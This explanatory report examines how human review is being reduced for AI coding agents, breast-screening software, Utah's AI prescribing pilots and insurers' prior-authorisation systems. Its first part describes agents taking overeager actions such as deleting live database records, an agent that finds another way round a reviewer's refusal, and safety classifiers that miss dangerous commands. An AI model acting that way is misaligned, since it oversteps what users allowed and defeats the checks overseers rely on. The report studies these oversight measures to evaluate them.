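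Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. That is fair, since everyday requests are usually clearer and people might disagree about what counts as overreach in a vague one. The test also predates Anthropic's later improvements. But it suggests that users shouldn't expect the classifier to make up for a vague request. Outsiders can't easily rerun Anthropic's own test because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released an open set of incidents for testing its check, as *SteerBench-Work* (2026) points out.

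OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox. A second agent reviews the other 720 and refuses 7. The first agent finds another way in 4 of those cases and asks the user in the other 3, so the user answers 3 prompts instead of 720. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of overeager actions. The test cases were artificial and may be easier than real incidents, as Anthropic's artificial cases were.

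### The same commands, judged by people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who checked every action carefully. Anthropic has since measured how carefully people check actions.

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

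| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Having them review every command it allowed would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Reviewing the prompts would also have taken a lot of time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes five seconds, and reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, they spend about ten hours on prompts for every dangerous command they stop.

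The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

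### How far to trust the comparison

The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would not hurt them. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Research on *automation complacency* suggests that having something at stake might not help much. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes this complacency as workers missing the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports on five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When the researchers showed them deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's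 confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Approving commands is a different task, but even if a personal stake tripled the rate at which the testers stopped dangerous commands, they would stop only 41% of them.

The test may also have favored the classifier. The commands were clearly dangerous and replaced whatever the agent had really proposed, so the user had probably said nothing that sounded like consent to them. The classifier would then rarely have had to judge whether the user's words amounted to consent, which is its hardest task. Anthropic also doesn't report a false alarm rate for this study, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

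Anthropic sells the product and published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) readily believed that the classifier does better than people who constantly have to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation.

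At Anthropic's invitation, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on artificial harmful actions and shared some of those it had missed. After Anthropic made changes, Apollo tested the classifier again on cases that Anthropic had never seen. The revised classifier caught about half of the actions that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes worked on new cases, but the tests didn't compare the classifier with people.

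In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams, but the published figures cover only Claude Code. Many users of the other apps aren't developers and would probably be even worse at judging commands. The classifier's miss rate could also change when the agent is sending emails instead of editing code.

### Harm in real sessions

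Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

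This evidence comes from real work, where mistakes had consequences, but the comparison is weaker than the tester study's because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more that an agent could damage.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Then 63 manual and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or the share it flagged, so outsiders can't rule this out.

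### Do people read plans more carefully?

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. By mid-2026 they were approving 97% of those requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March.

The contrast suggests that people do read plans, which come at a natural pause and describe the work in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the typical permission prompt, a one-line raw command, gives the user the least information.

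But users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning, and they may do that because they want a different page layout, not because they caught a mistake. Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do, and people who ask for a plan may already be more careful. Researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as the August study did with commands, to find out whether users notice them.

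People can also follow an agent too readily on larger decisions. In an Anthropic experiment from October 2026, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. They made four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, the researchers randomly assigned the agent one of two reasonable options to argue for. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed.

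Both options were defensible and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind, so these weren't errors. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it didn't.

The analysts' explanations are more worrying for anyone who wants to learn from recorded reasons. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that 77% of analysts used the agent's arguments to explain their decisions, while only 15% named AI as the source. An organisation that stored those explanations would be recording the agent's reasoning as its analysts' own.

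Approving a plan also doesn't settle each step. A plan to "remove old branches" leaves open which ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than asked without breaking any permission rule. It makes sense to combine the two kinds of review, with a person deciding what the agent should do and the classifier checking each step. Claude Code supports this by letting the user approve a plan and then continue in auto mode.

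Experienced users already work in a similar way. They let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. This requires the skill and attention to notice when the agent is going wrong, which is harder with several agents at once. Developers who read an agent's code closely may still approve its actions without much thought, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that there is little research on whether they do.

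### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a service runs on. Its testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they had to pick out one bad command among many routine ones. A team can arrange for its reviewers to see far fewer routine commands.

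In auto mode, users can set rules that always require a person's approval for particular actions, while the classifier checks the rest. A bank could require approval only for changes to its payments database. Its engineers might then see three prompts a week instead of dozens a day.

Fewer prompts may not be enough, since the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt should also include what a reviewer needs to know, such as which database the command affects, how many records it will delete and whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends making clear whether the user could recover from the action. The bank could then measure its reviewers' miss rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous command that can't run.

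The agent's access should also be limited, because the classifier and the reviewers will sometimes miss things. If the agent's account can only read the payments database, the agent can't delete the records, even if both approve the command. Anthropic says it has put most of its engineering effort into limits of this kind.

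## Medicine: reducing human review in breast screening and prescribing

Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands to find out how many its testers missed. In breast screening, many missed cancers are discovered without a planted test, because a woman whose cancer the radiologists overlooked will often notice a lump before her next appointment. Researchers can therefore measure what happens when radiologists do fewer readings, and they have done so in a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Utah is reducing human review of prescriptions written by AI, but with much less evidence.

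### One radiologist for most mammograms, two for the riskiest

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either sees something suspicious, a discussion usually settles whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* explains that double reading makes screening more accurate but takes up a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists.

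The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many people read it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

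| Risk score | Readers | What the software showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or above, the riskiest 1% or so | Two | The same, with a flag. Readers had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists had instructions to read each mammogram without the marks and turn the marks on only at the end. They made every decision, and at least one of them read every mammogram, however low its score. The 342 mammograms that the software failed to analyse went to standard double reading.

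The radiologists also often overruled the software's highest-risk flags, recalling only 39% of the 655 women whose mammograms received one. If the software had recalled all of these women automatically, about 400 more would have had further tests, and the trial's false alarms would have risen by up to half.

### More cancers found, and no more false alarms

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
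|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | About 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | About 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The true increase in cancers found could plausibly be from 9% to 51%, and a difference as large as 29% would very rarely arise by chance alone.

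The last row comes from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). It counts *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one, after the screening found nothing. Counting them is the closest screening comes to auditing the cases it cleared. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed narrowly. The trial shows that fewer human readings did not cause many more interval cancers, but it doesn't show that the AI prevented any.

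In the final report, sensitivity (the share of all known cancers that screening found) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of that improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 76 more found at screening and only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Chance may explain some of the other 65. The rest were probably either cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening or cancers so slow-growing that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding the first kind earlier is a real benefit, but treating the second kind means unnecessary surgery.

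The types of cancer detected are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, the AI group had 21 more of the more aggressive types, but it also had more of the lowest grade (100 versus 67). It will take longer to learn whether the procedure prevents deaths.

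Lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, was an exception. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without. The numbers are small, so the difference could be chance, and an earlier retrospective study did not find that these cancers get low risk scores. But a programme that adopts AI should count lobular cancers separately, because a rise in the total number of cancers found could hide a fall in one type.

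MASAI compared a whole package of AI support, including the scores, the marks and the sorting, with reading without AI. So it can't show whether a second radiologist would have found more cancers among the mammograms that only one person read. It also used one brand of software and one brand of X-ray machine in one country.

### When nobody reads the mammogram

If every mammogram still has one human reader, AI can't save much more than half of the radiologists' work, and the MASAI trial already saved 44%. To save more, a programme has to let the software clear some mammograms without a human reader.

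Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba, Spain, tested this in a trial of 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. The software labelled low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Other radiologists also double-read every woman's mammogram in the standard way, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women and nobody had to rely on the software alone.

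The AI method reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. Since two radiologists read every mammogram that the software didn't clear, the software must have cleared roughly 64% of them. This is the best evidence for removing the last human reader, but an overall gain can hide missed cancers. Suppose standard reading finds 600 cancers in 100,000 women, and 20 of those are in mammograms that the software would clear. If the software also helps radiologists find 110 extra cancers in the remaining mammograms, the total rises by 15% to 690, even though the AI method misses 20 cancers that standard reading would have found.

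A programme could avoid those 20 misses by having one radiologist read each cleared mammogram, as in MASAI. In this example that would take about 64,000 readings, or 3,200 for each cancer found, compared with about 333 in ordinary double reading. That might be reasonable in a country with plenty of radiologists, but a country where women wait months for a result might save more lives by using the radiologists elsewhere. Either way, the programme has to know how many cancers are in the cleared group, which it can't work out from the total detection rate.

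The workload saved and the cancers missed both depend heavily on the threshold score for clearing a mammogram without human review. A 2019 study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams*, tested several thresholds on 2,652 mammograms, 653 of which showed cancer. Clearing those with a score of 1 or 2 saved 17% of the reading but excluded 1% of the cancers from human review. Clearing everything up to 5 saved 47% but excluded 7%. Software has improved since then, but raising the threshold still saves more reading at the risk of missing more cancers.

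Removing only the second reader is a smaller step. In a French study covered in Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, AI rated 76.6% of mammograms as low-risk, and the researchers thought programmes could skip the second reading for these. One of the 12 additional cancers was in that group. With only 12 cancers, the true share of additional cancers that AI would rate low-risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 38%.

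A new version of the software can also change what a threshold means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that an older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. The software can therefore overlook the same cancers that radiologists do, so it isn't a fully independent check on their work, though some of those cancers may not have been visible yet.

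*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concluded that AI was well supported as a second reader but that the evidence needed to let it replace the radiologist was lacking. MASAI's final report came too late for the review but doesn't change that conclusion, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The Spanish trial does weaken the conclusion. A programme that wanted to let AI clear mammograms without a radiologist could still have radiologists check a sample of them and track interval cancers among the rest.

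### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The app scores the acne, chooses one of eight creams or gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. State law normally requires a licensed person to prescribe, but Utah has waived that rule for a one-year pilot.

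The app must block some patients or send them to a physician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these *hard stops* cover people under 18, people with severe acne, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and patients whose other conditions make the drugs unsafe. The app may not prescribe pills.

Physicians become less involved over three stages. The patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and the other details come from the state.

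| Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy. Two physicians must approve it |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after the app has sent it |
| From then on | A sample of at least 10% each month, plus every reported side effect or disagreement |

To move on to the next stage, the app must reach a set number of patients, match the physicians' decisions on at least 95% of its prescriptions, and not have missed a single hard stop, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If a patient has a severe reaction, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

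This is a more careful way to reduce review than ending it on a fixed date. Acne is also a sensible place to start, since the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. But the state can learn only a limited amount from 100 or 500 patients.

### What 100 and 500 clean cases can show

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the highest plausible error rate is about 3% by the 3/*n* rule. If they still find none after 500, it is 0.6%. That is enough to rule out an app that often chooses the wrong cream. But if 10,000 people used the app, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors.

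The evidence on hard stops is weaker, because only patients who should trigger one can test them. Suppose 5 of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluding condition, and the app catches all 5. It could still miss up to 45% of such patients. If it catches all 25 such patients in the first 500, it could still miss up to 11%. Testing the app on 300 invented patients who should each trigger a hard stop would be faster than waiting for more real ones. If the app caught them all, it could still miss up to 1% of cases like those. The state says independent auditors will stress-test the app's safeguards, which would be a good time to run this test.

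If the app meets the 95% requirement by matching the physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. As in a replay, counting disagreements also treats them all as equally serious, but a disagreement about which of two similar gels to prescribe matters much less than one about a dangerous drug interaction.

Reviews would miss some harms, which would be found only if patients reported them. A reviewing physician can check whether the prescription fits the photographs and the answers. But if a woman doesn't yet know that she is pregnant, her answers will be wrong, and the physician will approve the same cream as the app. Swelling or a severe rash may begin days after the review. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500, and it would take about 30,000 patients without a reaction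 to show that it was no more common than that.

Nolla has evidence beyond the live pilot. Its chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Tests this large are better at finding common errors than a test with 100 patients. Testing with live patients is still necessary because they take blurred photographs and skip questions.

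The monthly sample is mainly useful for catching problems that persist. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 5 had a serious error, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 5. Over six months at that rate, the chance would be about 96%.

Nolla hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and is exploring birth control prescriptions. A clean record with acne creams would be poor evidence that the app could safely prescribe the pill, which can in rare cases cause dangerous blood clots. Five hundred patients would be far too few to learn whether the app recognised the women most at risk.

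### How to count a disagreement

Utah had already learned about staged review from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which licenses the state's physicians, objected that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a medical decision because a patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

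TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a physician's review, which is tolerable in a new system.

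But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that 97% of renewals were found appropriate by at least one physician. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve. An AI with these results would meet the acne pilot's 95% requirement only if the second physician's approvals counted.

The higher figure is biased because a second opinion on rejections alone can only raise the rate of agreement. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all the recommendations. Second opinions are reasonable because physicians often disagree, but a fair count would also require them for a random sample of approvals.

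The state improved the pilot by requiring Doctronic to reach 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before moving to lighter review. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure pills and 10 of antidepressants would have counted as enough evidence for both. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs.

Nolla met the licensing board before launching the acne pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Having the board choose the physician should help, because a reviewer who depends on the company for work may hesitate to reject too many of its prescriptions.

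Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, warns that companies may later make big changes to an approved system without the same scrutiny. This matters because a new version of the software used on the Norwegian mammograms scored the same cancers differently. If Nolla replaces the model behind its app after the 500th patient, physicians should go back to reviewing every prescription until the new model has its own track record.

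### Losing the skill to check

Both programmes rely on people to take over when the software fails. In MASAI, two radiologists read any mammogram the software couldn't analyse, and in Utah, physicians resume full review after a severe reaction. This works only if these people are still good at the job, and they may get worse at it if they rarely practise without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but where doctors still did some colonoscopies without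 it. The researchers compared those colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the centres introduced the AI.

Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

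However, this was an observational study, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but searched less carefully because they had got used to the software pointing things out. That would harm patients just as much, but might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it.

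MASAI can't show whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it. The AI group found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the software. That improvement doesn't measure how well they would read without it. Each radiologist also rolled a die before every session to decide whether to use AI, so about half of their sessions were ordinary double reading, which kept them practising without it.

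A programme that adopted AI for everyone would lose that practice. Its radiologists would also read fewer mammograms. If the number of radiologists stayed the same, someone who used to read 5,000 a year would read about 2,800. If the software cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, radiologists would see far fewer normal breasts, which they need to know well to recognise an abnormal one.

At little cost, the programme could keep selecting one session in ten at random for radiologists to read without AI. Comparing their results with and without AI would show whether their unaided reading was getting worse. Old mammograms with known outcomes would give a faster answer, because screening finds only about 6 cancers per 1,000 women and it would take a great many new mammograms to detect a decline. Once a year, a radiologist could read 200 old ones without AI, including 50 from women later found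 to have cancer, and compare the score with the previous year's.

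## Health insurance: automatic approvals and human denials

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whatever score the software gave it. Some American states have a different rule for health insurance, where software may approve a request for treatment by itself but only a qualified person may refuse one. Insurers generally say they already work this way, but it is much harder to establish whether the person who signs a refusal actually made the decision.

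### Two errors that fall on different people

*Prior authorisation* means that an insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient gets it. The doctor sends a request with medical notes, and the insurer checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it (*medical necessity*). Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

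Suppose a hospital asks an insurer to pay for two weeks in a nursing facility for an 84-year-old woman who has broken her hip. If the insurer wrongly approves, it pays perhaps $8,000 for care she didn't need, and an auditor can find the claim in its files. If it wrongly refuses, she may have to pay the $8,000 herself, or go home too early and fall again. She can appeal, but HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) explains that patients in her position often wait in hospital for five or six days while the insurer decides, which exposes them to infections and falls.

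The online shop lost money on bad refunds and on angry customers, so it had a reason to count both kinds of error. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a request, unless somebody appeals. If one wrongly refused patient in ten appeals and wins, each wrong refusal of the nursing stay still saves the insurer $7,200 on average, before the cost of handling appeals. An insurer that set its risk threshold to minimise its own costs would therefore refuse too many people. This is a good reason for a law to treat approvals and refusals differently.

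Wrong approvals can hurt patients too. An unnecessary spinal implant carries the risks of surgery, and wasted money raises premiums and taxes. Doctors may also learn which phrases bring an instant approval. Insurers therefore still need to audit a sample of automatic approvals. But since they approve more than nine requests in ten, they could automate many approvals without letting software deny any requests.

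### What California and Arizona require

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in effect since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The law also has disclosure and audit requirements, according to the law firm Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

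Legislators changed Arizona's law a lot before it took effect on 1 July 2026. An early version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), provided that "artificial intelligence may not be used to deny a claim". The enacted sections don't mention AI. They require an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

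The final wording is broader in one useful way, because an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. But the word "solely" leaves a gap, because a medical director who reads the software's recommendation and one line of the doctor's notes has relied on two sources. Neither state sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to publish how often their physicians overrule the software.

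The state laws also don't apply to many patients. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the Arizona law as covering commercial insurance. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage or the plans that big employers fund themselves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that they could use an algorithm to help make a decision but had to base the decision on the individual patient.

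### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which it had announced in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need approval for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests, and a human clinician has to review every refusal.

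The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That safeguard may do little. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has carried out the procedure and submitted a claim. Few clinics will want to do a $6,000 procedure that Medicare has already declined to cover. If a company's share were 10%, a refusal that stood would earn it $600. If one wrong refusal in ten led to a successful appeal, the company would still average $540 per wrong refusal.

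CMS has other ways to discourage wrong refusals. It audits decisions, and its *WISeR Payment Methodology* allows it to cut a company's pay for inaccuracy or expel the company from the pilot. How well the audits discourage wrong refusals depends on how many refusals CMS checks and whether its auditors find the errors. Doctors may also resubmit a refused request as often as they like at the company's expense, according to questions and answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

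CMS warned four of the six companies about problems in the first months, according to letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at the Washington company. The New Jersey company accepted responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

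Cohen (2026) writes for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. The clearest evidence of delay comes from a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

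A rule that only clinicians may refuse requests doesn't reduce delays like these, and may add to them. Every request that the software can't approve has to wait for a clinician, so a company that hires too few clinicians can hold up care without refusing anyone. The Texas company, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care", but officials estimated that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Traditional Medicare approved about 77% of its other prior authorisation requests in 2024, though the comparison is rough because CMS chose the new procedures on suspicion of waste.

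The pilot's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal. A House committee has approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-known example of nominal human review involved Cigna's PxDx, a fairly simple program that checked whether the tests and treatments on a bill were on the insurer's accepted list for the diagnosis. If they weren't, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch with many others. A former Cigna doctor told Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), "We literally click and submit." Their article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average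 of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full-time for the two months. Batch signing therefore removed nearly all of the cost of reviewing refusals. Requiring a real review makes refusals more accurate, and it also makes them more expensive, which gives an insurer a reason to refuse less often.

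Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it sped up payments to doctors, and that it could not deny anyone care because it checked bills after treatment. These patients did risk an unexpected bill rather than a delayed operation, but that doesn't answer the complaint about the doctors. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the denials came from the list of accepted tests, not from medical review. Cigna could have defended the list as an automatic rule with a measured false-alarm rate, but the doctors' signatures made the denials look like individual medical judgements.

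Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The case has not gone to trial.

### UnitedHealth: who decides when a stay ends?

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility by comparing them with past patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care until he died. In their lawsuit, his estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

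UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether a patient still needs the facility, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who alone can refuse care. The company says the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict, which it says helps families and staff plan for the patient's return home.

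On paper, this is what the state laws call for. But UnitedHealth also says coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay, though the final schedule is up to them. The prediction could therefore affect refusals even if no physician sees it. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending it. If a short prediction leads to reviews on days 10, 15, 20 and 25, she has about a 19% chance of losing coverage too early. If she is reviewed only on days 20 and 25, the chance is about 10%.

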